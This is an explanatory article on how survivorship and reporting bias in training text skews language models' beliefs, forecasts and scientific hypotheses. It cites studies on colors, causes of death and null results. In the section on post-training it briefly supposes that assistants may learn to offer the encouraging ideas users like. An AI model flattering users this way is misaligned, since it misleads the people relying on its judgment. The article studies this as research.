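# Survivorship bias in the text that trains language models, and its effects on beliefs, forecasts and values

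## What survivorship bias is and how it enters a language model

Survivorship bias is the error of treating the cases that passed a selection as if they represented all cases. The standard example comes from the statistician Abraham Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), a set of Second World War memoranda on bombers. Wald had records of hits only for the planes that came back, so few holes in a part could mean that planes hit there did not return. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found good evidence that Wald reasoned this way, but very little for the popular story that he talked the generals out of armouring the wrong place.

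Survivorship bias can distort conclusions about causes as easily as conclusions about rates. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems during their design, gives the example of studying only software startups that are still in business. Researchers would find that these companies had technically skilled founders and plenty of venture capital, and might conclude that these make a startup succeed, even though many failed startups had both too.

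A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of writing, called its corpus. Most of the model's information about the world comes from this corpus, which contains only writing that has survived.

### From event to training document

Suppose a project fails. Before an account of the failure can reach a model, it has to pass a series of selection stages:

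1. Writing: somebody has to put the event into words, which for most events nobody does.
2. Publication: the writer, an employer or an editor has to let other people read it.
3. Staying online: the page has to remain up until a copy exists elsewhere.
4. Crawling: a crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, has to fetch it. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of such copies.
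5. Filtering: the developer's quality filter, a rule or a classifier that decides which crawled documents enter the corpus, has to keep it.
6. Deduplication: the developer removes repeated or nearly repeated documents, which changes how often a story counts.

Some text reaches the corpus in fewer steps. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that corpora also draw on books, code and social media. Developers usually do not publish the composition in detail. Outsiders can study Common Crawl and the open corpora, but often not the mixture used to train a particular commercial model.

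Each stage has a survival rate, the probability that a given kind of text gets through. The corpus becomes biased when this rate depends on what a text says or who wrote it. If every stage instead discarded 99 documents in 100 at random, the corpus would be small but representative.

### The arithmetic of selection

The distortion has an exact form, which is Bayes's rule applied to survival:

p(x | S=1) = P(S=1 | x) p(x) / P(S=1)

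Here x is a kind of case, such as a successful project, and p(x) is its share of all cases. S is 1 if a case made it into the text and 0 if it did not. P(S=1 | x) is the survival rate for that kind of case, and P(S=1) is the survival rate over all kinds. p(x | S=1) is the kind's share of the surviving text. A kind that survives at three times the average rate makes up three times its true share of that text.

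Suppose 20 of 100 projects succeed, and people write up 60% of the successes and 10% of the failures. That makes 12 accounts of success and 8 of failure, so the success rate among the accounts is 60%, while the true rate is 20%. The formula gives the same result, since 20 of the 100 projects left an account, so P(S=1) is 0.2, and 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 0.6. If a second stage, perhaps a filter that favors polished prose, then keeps 90% of the success stories and 60% of the failure stories, on average 10.8 and 4.8 remain, and the success rate in the text rises to about 69%.

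| | Successes | Failures | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 20 | 80 | 20% | 0.25 |
| After writing | 12 | 8 | 60% | 1.5 |
| After the filter | 10.8 | 4.8 | 69% | 2.25 |

The last column gives the number of successes per failure, and it makes the pattern easier to see. Write the formula once for successes and once for failures, divide the one by the other, and P(S=1) cancels:

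odds in the text = odds in the world × (survival rate of successes / survival rate of failures)

The ratio is 60/10 = 6 for writing and 90/60 = 1.5 for the filter, so the odds of success rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 6 × 1.5 = 2.25. The ratios multiply across any number of stages, as long as each survival rate is measured among the documents that reached that stage. Mild preferences can therefore produce a large bias over several stages. Six stages with a ratio of only 1.5 each would multiply the odds by more than 11 and make a true success rate of 20% look like 74%.

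The ratio can also favour failure. Newspapers report plane crashes but not safe landings, so a reader who estimated the accident rate from the news would overestimate it. Two stages of selection can also have opposite biases that partly cancel.

The example is simplified in that each project has at most one account. Writers retell a famous success hundreds of times, and deduplication removes copies but not new retellings. For such cases, the calculation must use the average number of surviving documents per event instead of the survival rate, which can make the ratio very large.

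### Why training picks up the skew

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of the corpus. It produces a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to samples. Pretraining usually minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the texts x in the corpus, where p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to x. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the corpus frequencies.

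In the project example, suppose that the words "The project" continue in the corpus with "succeeded" 60% of the time and with "failed" 40% of the time. A model that gives "succeeded" a probability of q has an average loss of −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). With natural logarithms, the loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67, and it is 1.05 at q = 0.2. Training would push a model that started with the true success rate towards 60%, because the loss leaves out the projects that nobody wrote about.

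Text frequency can affect a language model's accuracy even on tasks where it should be irrelevant. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, a leading model that year, decode a simple cipher with exactly one right answer. The model got 51% right when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

### Why a model need not believe what is frequent

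A model doesn't necessarily believe whatever its corpus repeats. The 60% above is the probability of one word after two others. Different documents, such as surveys, audits and textbooks, bear on the question "What share of projects succeed?" If those documents give 20%, the same training that fits 60% to the sentence fits 20% to the question. The corpus also contains warnings about its own gaps. Casselman searched the web for Wald and aircraft and found many dramatic headlines about missing bullet holes, so a model trained on web text has probably been trained on many explanations of survivorship bias.

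Wagner and Abend (2025) base their position paper, *Express Your Doubts*, on the gap between what people say and what is true. Their example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails. If a model is just completing a sentence about the toss, its probabilities reflect how people write about coins. If a user wants the best single guess, the model should answer heads every time, because that maximises accuracy. The coin's actual bias is the right answer only when the user asks for the probability itself, so Wagner and Abend prefer probabilities that a model states outright to those read from its tokens. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe models in which the two differ. When told that a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, these models repeat the figure correctly but generate tosses with token probabilities that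 do not match it. "Belief" can therefore mean a stated answer or a tendency in generated text, and evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

How often claims appear in the training text does not by itself determine which of two contradictory claims a model prefers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% on it, with every error the generator could have produced included in the comparison. When the errors all followed a single false rule, the share was 48.8%, which Krestnikov counts as no preference. However, smaller models showed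 no preference for the truth even when the errors were random, and a false rule of a different design narrowly lost to the correct one.

Survivorship bias looks more like the consistent rule than like random noise, because it repeatedly tilts accounts in the same direction. This is a reason to doubt that models will correct for it on their own. The analogy is imperfect, though, because Krestnikov's models were trained on both the truth and the error, whereas a failure that nobody recorded leaves nothing to set against the success stories.

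Repetition can also outweigh the quality of a source, at least within a prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave models documents that contradicted one another. The models favored some types of source over others, but repeating a less credible source's claim was enough to reverse that preference. The experiment did not test whether repetition in a training corpus has the same effect.

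A model can also commit survivorship bias in its own reasoning, whatever the proportions of successes and failures in its training text. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for this. Each model read about a pool of good and bad items and rated how well a trait distinguished the good ones from the bad. The prompt always said that between 90% and 95% of the good items had the trait, but only one of its two versions gave the figure for the bad items, which was nearly the same. On a scale where 0 means that leaving out this figure made no difference and 1 is the maximum, the models averaged 0.41. GPT-4o scored 0.79 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about zero.

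Some of that effect may be reasonable, since people usually have a reason for mentioning a trait. These models are also at least two years old. But to the extent that the effect is a fault, it comes from what the model infers from the prompt, so a perfectly balanced corpus might not fix it.

### Post-training, calibration and the Brier score

Most people use a language model only after post-training has turned it into an assistant, using demonstrations of good answers, human preferences between answers, or rewards. The demonstrations are also selected, because their makers include only responses they consider helpful. Rewards can move the model away from the distribution of its corpus. As Wagner and Abend point out, a reward attaches to a single answer rather than a spread of answers, so a model maximizes its reward by putting all its probability on the best one, and developers add a penalty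 to keep it near its pretraining distribution. Post-training might weaken a skew that came from the corpus, leave it unchanged or add a new one. Kalai and colleagues credit post-training with reducing some errors that base models copy from their corpora, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Judging a model's probabilities requires two measures, calibration and the Brier score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

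In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 projects succeeded. A forecaster who relies on the written accounts gives every project a 60% chance of success. The squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 for each success and 0.6² = 0.36 for each failure, so the Brier score is (20 × 0.16 + 80 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.32. A forecaster who says 50% every time would do better, scoring 0.25. One who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16.

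Forecasting skill involves more than calibration. Suppose someone picks out 20 promising projects from 100, gives each a 50% chance and sees 10 succeed, then gives the other 80 a 12.5% chance and sees 10 of those succeed. This forecaster is as well calibrated as one who always says 20%, but gets a better score, about 0.14, for also distinguishing the more promising projects from the rest.

Calibration is always relative to some population. Of the 20 projects with a written account, 12 succeeded, so the forecaster who says 60% is calibrated for those projects. Base models also tend to be well calibrated, which can be more reassuring than it should be. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated. Instruction-tuning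 with reinforcement learning broke this calibration, as did having the model reason in writing before it answered.

Kalai and colleagues offer a simple reason why base models are well calibrated. If an easy rescaling of a model's probabilities would bring them closer to the corpus frequencies, it would also lower the training loss, so training should already have made that change. But this is only a reason to expect calibration to the text. The text mostly matches the world on trivia, but it may not on how often projects succeed, and a base model could then be well calibrated to its corpus and badly wrong about projects. For any such failure, Hu and colleagues recommend asking which distribution the model produces and which one it ought to match.

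### Three questions for every case

Plenty of writing on the subject goes straight from a skewed corpus to a skewed model. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), for instance, argues that a model trained mostly on positive results inherits a picture of science in which most experiments succeed. That may well be right. But it is an argument and not a measurement, and it runs together three questions that need separate evidence:

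- Is the text selected?
- Does the model's belief follow the selection?
- Does changing the selection change the belief?

Researchers need a count from outside the text to show that the text is selected. Wald had such a count in the worked example in his memoranda, where 400 planes set out and 380 returned. A corpus doesn't include a list of the events that left no document, so researchers must find a register, a survey or an earlier snapshot to compare it with before they can estimate what is missing.

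One can test whether a model's beliefs reflect the selection in its training text by asking it for a rate and comparing the answer with the true rate and the rate in the text. In the project example, an answer near 20% would suggest that the statistics in the corpus had influenced the model more than the stories, and an answer between 60% and 69% would suggest that the stories had more influence. A match with the text does not prove that the text is the cause, because post-training that teaches an assistant to be encouraging could produce the same optimism from a balanced corpus.

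To establish the cause, researchers have to train two models on corpora that differ only in how the text was selected, much as Krestnikov varied the errors and held their frequency fixed, and then see whether the models' answers differ. This is very expensive at the size of a commercial model. Researchers can use small models or change only a late stage of training, but they then have to argue that the result also holds for the models people use.

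## Facts that people rarely write down

The first stage of selection is writing, where people tend to leave out what everyone already knows. This creates reporting bias, a gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) looked for this gap in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. They found "murdered" 2,843,529 times and "breathed" only 725,034 times. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by 15 to 1. "Won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", although races rarely have more winners than losers.

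Nobody needs a survey to know that breathing is more common than murder. For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme had US figures for 2006 to set against the text. Dividing the mentions by the crashes gives the last column:

| | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

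The absolute numbers in that column mean little, because the web text covers many years and countries. But planes got about 18,000 times as many mentions per crash as cars.

Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. People leave out what their audience can work out alone, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as a principle of conversation, and they prefer subjects that others find interesting. These habits sometimes conflict. Brown hair is ordinary, but people care about looks, so the web text mentioned it more often than red hair (594,997 times against 382,989), though brown-haired people outnumber redheads by far more than that. A scratch on somebody's arm is unusual, but hardly anyone mentions it because it doesn't matter. So rarity alone doesn't predict how much text will overstate how common something is, and no single correction for rarity would fix a corpus.

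Selective records can mislead even a system that doesn't learn from raw text. Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge entered by hand, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it only had records of famous people from that time.

Obvious facts do appear in text, but usually only in passing. Someone who writes "Both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. A program that counts phrases will miss these facts, but a language model might learn them because it is trained to predict such sentences too.

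### What early models picked up

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, then leading models. They gave the models openings such as "The person is" and recorded the score of each verb that could follow. They compared the scores with estimates of how often 20 actions and events occur in an American's lifetime, from about 660 million breaths to 0.004 murders.

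The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Simple phrase counts from the web had a divergence of 2.94 from reality. RoBERTa's was 3.08, and BERT's and GPT-2's were both 3.77, so all three models were further from the truth than the raw counts. RoBERTa scored being murdered almost ten times as high as breathing. Some estimates did improve on the counts. For example, BERT gave breathing about 2% of its total score, compared with 0.35% in the phrase counts, but the true share was 24%.

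This test was harsh because a writer who begins with "The person is" is expected to say something worth saying, and no sensible writer would continue with "breathing" 660 million times for every death. Shwartz and Choi acknowledged that the scores aren't frequencies, but used them because other researchers treat them as a measure of plausibility. The result is better evidence of what these models tended to write than of how they would have answered a question about breathing.

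Colors allow a fairer comparison, because people can answer "What color are most bananas?" In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colors. They also counted colors in text. In Google's collection of scanned books, "green banana" appeared more than four times as often as "yellow banana". Writers named a color in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical color, such as carrots, and in 20% of mentions of objects that come in any color, such as shirts.

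Paik and colleagues then had 14 text-only models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". On average, the models' color distributions correlated at about 0.63 with the phrase counts and only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's judgments. The models did worst on objects with a single typical color, which writers are most likely to leave out. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits how well a model can understand language.

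People who depend on other people's words for this information have a similar problem. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research on blind people, whose beliefs about the usual colors of animals reflect the inadequate information in what sighted people say. This suggests that the problem comes mostly from the evidence and would affect any learner with no other source.

### Whether size and images removed the error

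Paik and colleagues' conclusion soon looked too strong. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger text-only models, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the same objects. For objects with one typical color, phrase counts gave the right color 44% of the time and RoBERTa 43%. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 got 82% right and the largest PaLM 81%. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its correlation with human judgments across all objects rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while its correlation with the phrase counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

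Without the examples, the largest PaLM got only 53% of the single-color objects right. The prompt's wording may also have mattered. It began "It is known that most bananas have the color", and Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned how people use "most". Mentions of green bananas can outnumber mentions of yellow ones in the text as a whole and still be rare in sentences about most bananas.

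However, a larger model's judgments can follow its training corpus more closely than a smaller model's. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) studied the OLMo models, whose developers publish the full training corpus. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products appear in the corpus's 7.4 trillion tokens, then asked two models which of a pair was more popular. The average correlation between the resulting rankings and the mention counts was 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

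Those figures are weaker evidence against the models than they look. The mention counts also had a correlation of 0.76 with Wikipedia page views, so a model that knew the true popularity of each item would match the counts fairly well. The obscure items provide better evidence. Page views barely tracked mentions there (0.10), yet the larger model's judgments still followed the mentions to some extent (0.31), which suggests that the text had an influence of its own. The results for bananas were different, possibly because text contains good evidence about their usual color for a model able to use it, whereas the number of mentions may be nearly all the evidence there is for an obscure product.

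Training on images helps models learn colors. Paik and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They trained a small classifier to read colors from each model's internal representations, and its answers had a correlation with human judgments of 0.64 for CLIP and 0.55 for the best text-only model. But most of these image models also learn from captions, which have their own reporting bias because people leave out much of what a photo shows. For example, someone may caption a photo "at the game today!" without mentioning the number of spectators.

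That example comes from *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), which examined four things that captions tend to omit: position, time, number and what is absent. In LAION, a collection of two billion web images with captions, the researchers estimated that only 0.1% of captions describe where one thing is relative to another. The single word "black" appears in 3.2%. They left color out of their tests because models can infer it. Black looks much the same on shoes as on a horse, whereas "before" has no consistent appearance.

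Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, that differed in size and amount of training. More computing power didn't improve results on questions about position or time, and it barely improved them on negation. It improved counting, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help, so the omissions don't seem to be limited to English speakers.

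Commercial models did much better on some of these tasks. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% on position, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 99%. On picking the caption that correctly described what an object was not, o1 scored 65% and GPT-4o scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. People found all the tasks trivial. These models date from 2024, and their makers don't disclose the training data, so it's hard to know whether size or deliberate data collection solved the problem of position.

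There is good evidence that deliberate collection can work. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from an existing dataset, only 2 captions contained a meaningful negation and 2 contained any information about time. With instructions to include these details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. People can easily supply the missing information but see no reason to unless asked.

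The researchers then gave the open model LLaVA-1.5 further training on one of two datasets, each with about 26,000 examples. When 6.9% of the examples involved counting, the model's score on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 50.7%. When 39% did, the score reached 54.4%. The gain is small, and the extra counting examples came from an existing set of questions, not from newly written captions. Still, the researchers varied the selection of training examples and measured the effect, which most work on reporting bias doesn't do.

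### Causes of death

Causes of death are a good subject for studying reporting bias, because governments register nearly every death and newspapers cover very few. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared causes of death in the United States in 2023 with news coverage of them. It counted the articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News's website that mentioned each of the 12 leading causes, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. Together, these causes accounted for 76% of deaths.

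Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the country that year, the ratio was over 18,000. Despite their different politics, the three outlets differed far less from one another than from the recorded deaths, so a corpus that balanced left-wing and right-wing news would still have much the same skew.

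The method from the previous section turns these shares into relative survival rates. The other 13 causes accounted for 44% of the deaths and 93% of the coverage, a ratio of coverage to deaths of 2.11. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage, a ratio of 0.125. On average, a death from one of the other causes therefore received about 17 times as much coverage as a death from heart disease or cancer.

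News coverage also reveals little about trends in deaths. Our World in Data cites a 2025 study by the communication researcher Calvin Isch, which found that changes in death rates explain only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage. Readers would learn almost nothing about whether murder was becoming more common by counting murder stories.

The 7% was measured in three news outlets, though. A training corpus also contains medical websites, textbooks and pages of official statistics, many of which discuss heart disease at length, so the share in a whole corpus could be much higher.

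### Knowing a statistic and using it

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tests how accurately language models reproduce statistics about the US population. Its ten datasets cover topics such as diabetes, drug use, income and arrests, but none is a register of deaths. The researchers asked models questions like "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and recorded the probabilities the models gave to "yes" and "no". They also asked directly for the probability that a 16-year-old had used marijuana, and the models chose from ranges such as 0–5%.

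A score of 0 meant that a model did no better than treating every answer as equally likely, and 100 meant that its figures were statistically indistinguishable from the survey's. On the simpler tasks, the best models averaged 22 when the researchers inferred the frequency from the models' answers and 41 when they asked the models for it directly.

Even a score of 41 is poor. On harder questions that combined several characteristics of a person, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini beat the open models. But always answering with the overall national rate would have scored 46, and if the researchers had set zero at that level, every model would have scored close to zero. Web search didn't help GPT-4.1 on the 11 tasks where it had scored zero, perhaps because few web pages give rates for such specific combinations. Newer models may do better. The scores also don't show whether the errors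 lean towards whatever makes news, so reporting bias is only one possible cause.

The gap between 22 and 41 is a separate problem from ignorance, and it is what one would expect from a model that fits its probabilities to its corpus. Suppose the corpus has two kinds of document about death: statistical pages, where heart disease and cancer make up 56% of deaths, and news stories, where they make up 7%. Let w be the probability, judging by the prompt, that the text is a statistical page. Then:

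p(heart disease or cancer | prompt) = 0.56w + 0.07(1 − w)

A question that mentions official mortality figures might raise w to 0.95, and the answer would be 54%, close to the truth. If the prompt reads like the start of a news story and w is 0.1, the answer is 12%. The model has predicted its corpus correctly in both cases. It can reproduce the official figure, but the second prompt doesn't elicit it.

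This does no harm in a short story, since readers don't expect fictional deaths to match death records. It matters in tasks that depend on how common something is, even though the user doesn't ask for a frequency, such as ranking a town's safety problems or inventing realistic patient records to test a hospital's software. A model that can name the leading causes of death could still put far too many stabbings in those records.

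The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. It fits PaLM's improvement after five examples, and the finding that models can repeat a coin's stated bias correctly and then generate tosses that don't match it. But the gap Plečko and colleagues found may have another explanation. If Wagner and Abend are right, a model that takes the yes-or-no question as a request for its best guess should favor the likelier answer, even if it knows the exact rate. A cleaner test would be to ask a model for the share of deaths from each cause, then have it invent a thousand deaths for a realistic town, and compare both sets of figures with the register.

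## Unpublished null results in science

A null result is a finding of no detectable effect, difference or relationship. Researchers are less likely to publish null results than positive ones, which support the hypothesis they set out to test. This tendency, called publication bias, is hard to measure because few registers list unpublished studies.

One exception is Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a US program that runs survey experiments for researchers who win its funding competition. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced 221 TESS experiments from 2002 to 2012. They searched for papers online and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they had found nothing. They called a result strong if all or most of the researchers' hypotheses were supported, null if all or most were unsupported,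 and mixed otherwise.

| | Null | Mixed | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments run | 48 | 82 | 91 |
| Written up | 17 (35%) | 72 (88%) | 87 (96%) |
| Published | 10 (21%) | 40 (49%) | 56 (62%) |

Nearly all of the bias came from researchers' decisions about what to write up. Strong results were 2.7 times as likely as null results to be written up. Among the results that were written up, strong ones were only 1.1 times as likely as null ones to be published, a difference that was not statistically significant. Together, these two steps raised the number of strong results per null result from 1.9 among all the experiments to 5.6 among the published ones.

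Poor quality doesn't explain the missing papers, because reviewers had approved every proposal and TESS requires samples large enough to detect the expected effect. Franco and colleagues also had detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen had given up because they thought null results were unpublishable, and nine had turned to other projects. The other two had instead published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easier to recruit.

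Null results are often lost before anyone writes them up, and better crawling or looser filters can't add them to a language model's training data. A paper that journals reject, by contrast, may still be online as a working paper that a crawler can copy.

The bias has since weakened, at least at TESS. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023, *Knowledge Production Processes*) surveyed people who had applied to the program between late 2012 and early 2018, and received answers about 544 of 794 proposals. Researchers were still more likely to write up and submit significant results, but much less so than a decade earlier. Once a paper was submitted, significance did not affect whether it was published. Training corpora also contain the older papers, though, so models will keep learning from the more biased literature for a long time.

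### Registered Reports

Some journals now decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows the result. Researchers submit their question and methods before doing the research, and reviewers assess the plan. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) present this format, called a Registered Report, as a remedy for a range of publication and reporting biases.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The first hypothesis in the article was supported in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

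If publication rates in TESS are typical, unpublished results can't explain the whole difference between 44% and 96%. Strong results in TESS were about three times as likely to be published as null ones. At that ratio, a true rate of 44% positive results would become about 70% in print. Reaching 96% would take a ratio of about 30.

Some of the remaining difference may come from flexible analysis. A researcher who tries several analyses and reports the one that worked produces too many false positives, and a plan approved in advance makes this harder. The two groups of papers may also test different hypotheses. Researchers might choose a Registered Report to check a famous finding they doubt, and use a standard paper for a prediction they consider safe. So 44% isn't necessarily the true success rate of hypotheses in psychology, although it is close to the 41% of TESS experiments that had strong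 results.

Similar signs appear in research on machine learning. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a 2024 review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that applied machine learning to equations of fluid flow. In 93% of them, researchers claimed to have beaten standard methods, but 79% of these claims relied on weak baselines. Selection can also show up in the published numbers. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) discusses programs that diagnose brain disorders, whose reported accuracy falls as the studies get larger. More data shouldn't make a program less accurate, but small studies produce more lucky results for researchers to publish.

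### Null hypotheses proposed by models

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, tested whether language models share this preference for positive findings. They collected 121,640 preprints, papers posted online without waiting for a journal, in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. All were posted after 2023. They left out preprints from arXiv, a server whose papers are in many training corpora, so that models would be less likely to have seen the answers.

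OpenAI's o3-mini read each preprint and extracted the background, the puzzle the authors wanted to solve, and their hypotheses. Then 26 models received only the background and the puzzle, and each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.

Most statistical tests involve a null hypothesis, the assumption of no effect that researchers usually hope to reject. Bao and colleagues were looking for hypotheses that actually predict no effect, which are much rarer. In one of their examples, the human authors predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not change how they felt about the opposing party. GPT-4o predicted that showing people more opposing views would make them warmer towards that party.

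The researchers trained a classifier to find such hypotheses, using 2,000 examples written by o3-mini, half of them null. It weighs the words in a text, including phrases such as "no effect", and averages the predictions of four standard statistical methods. It correctly classified 99.5% of examples held back from training.

An error rate of 0.5% is less reassuring than it sounds, because null hypotheses are so rare. It could mean five false alarms per 1,000 papers, when the authors proposed null hypotheses in only about eight per 1,000. False alarms must be much rarer than that, since the classifier flagged null hypotheses from some models only once in 10,000 papers. It is more likely to have missed some null hypotheses that the models worded in unusual ways.

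The authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. The table gives the rates for some of the models on a random 10,000 of the preprints and on 10,000 journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint.

| | Null hypotheses per 10,000 preprints | Null hypotheses per 10,000 journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 103 | 101 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 29 |
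| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 |
| o3 | 2 | 2 |
| o1 | 1 | 0 |

Giving the models a paper's whole introduction made no consistent difference. Web search didn't help either. A "deep research" system that could look up earlier studies proposed one null hypothesis across 10,000 preprints. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. None of these models is among today's leading ones, and newer models may behave differently.

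The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models. Scientists have usually seen their data by the time they write a paper, and those who found no effect may claim to have predicted this. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that such undisclosed hindsight is common, and that authors can draw on preliminary results that no model has. Part of the gap may therefore reflect what the authors knew rather than a greater willingness to predict null results.

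The wording of some puzzles also favored a positive answer. In one, the question was how doctors could effectively clear the aging tumor cells that remain after chemotherapy, which leaves little room to propose that a treatment won't work. Two annotators checked 300 puzzles and found hints about the authors' hypotheses in 8% and 18% of them. Even if hints had ruled out a null hypothesis in 18% of papers, removing them would raise the models' rates by only about a fifth, far too little to close the gap.

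People who ask for a hypothesis usually want an interesting one, so these rates are only weak evidence of how the models would answer if asked for the probability that a particular treatment has no effect.

### Missing text or post-training

Bao and colleagues suggest that publication bias may be one cause, because models are trained on a literature with too few null results. But the human rate comes from papers that people wrote and posted, so most of the missing studies had already dropped out. A model that matched the frequencies in such papers would propose null hypotheses about as often as their authors. Missing studies may explain why the human rate is so low, but not why GPT-4o's is about 50 times lower.

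Statements of no effect are common in scientific text. Bao and colleagues ran their classifier on every sentence in the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. About a quarter of the abstracts, or nine to ten million, contained at least one null statement. But papers seldom predict that something will make no difference.

So something probably makes null hypotheses rarer in the models' output than in the text. Bao and colleagues suggest that training compresses the corpus, which degrades rare forms of reasoning most. Models may also favor the most likely answer, as with the biased coin in the first section. A model that did this would never propose a null hypothesis, even if it correctly put the chance of one at 1%.

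Post-training could strengthen this habit or teach a model to offer the encouraging ideas that users like. If it does either, base models should propose more null hypotheses than the assistants made from them. Bao and colleagues compared three such pairs and concluded that base models don't consistently propose more. After post-training, Qwen3-4B proposed 71.1% fewer null hypotheses and Ministral-3B proposed 91.0% fewer, but OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more.

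That is true, but two of the drops are large. The base version of Ministral proposed null hypotheses 11 times as often as the assistant, a fall of 91%, while a 3% rise could easily be chance when the numbers are this small. Post-training seems to suppress null hypotheses in some models and have little effect in others. The DeepSeek models in the table are consistent with this. R1 and V3 come from the same base model, but R1 had much more reinforcement learning to make it reason, and it proposed null hypotheses a quarter as often as V3 on the preprints.

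This evidence is still limited. The three pairs are all small models, and base models follow instructions badly, so some of their null hypotheses may be noise. A useful next step would be to compare base models with the human authors on the same papers. If the base models matched the authors, missing text could not explain why the assistants fall short, but if they fell well below, pretraining would be at least partly responsible. Researchers would have to change the corpus to find out whether more null results would help, and Bao and colleagues did not do this.

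### Whether models are making the literature more positive

Among the 39 million abstracts, the share with no null statement had been falling for years, perhaps because of reforms such as Registered Reports. It rose sharply in both fields after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and more so in medicine. If AI caused the rise, future models will learn from a more one-sided literature than today's models did.

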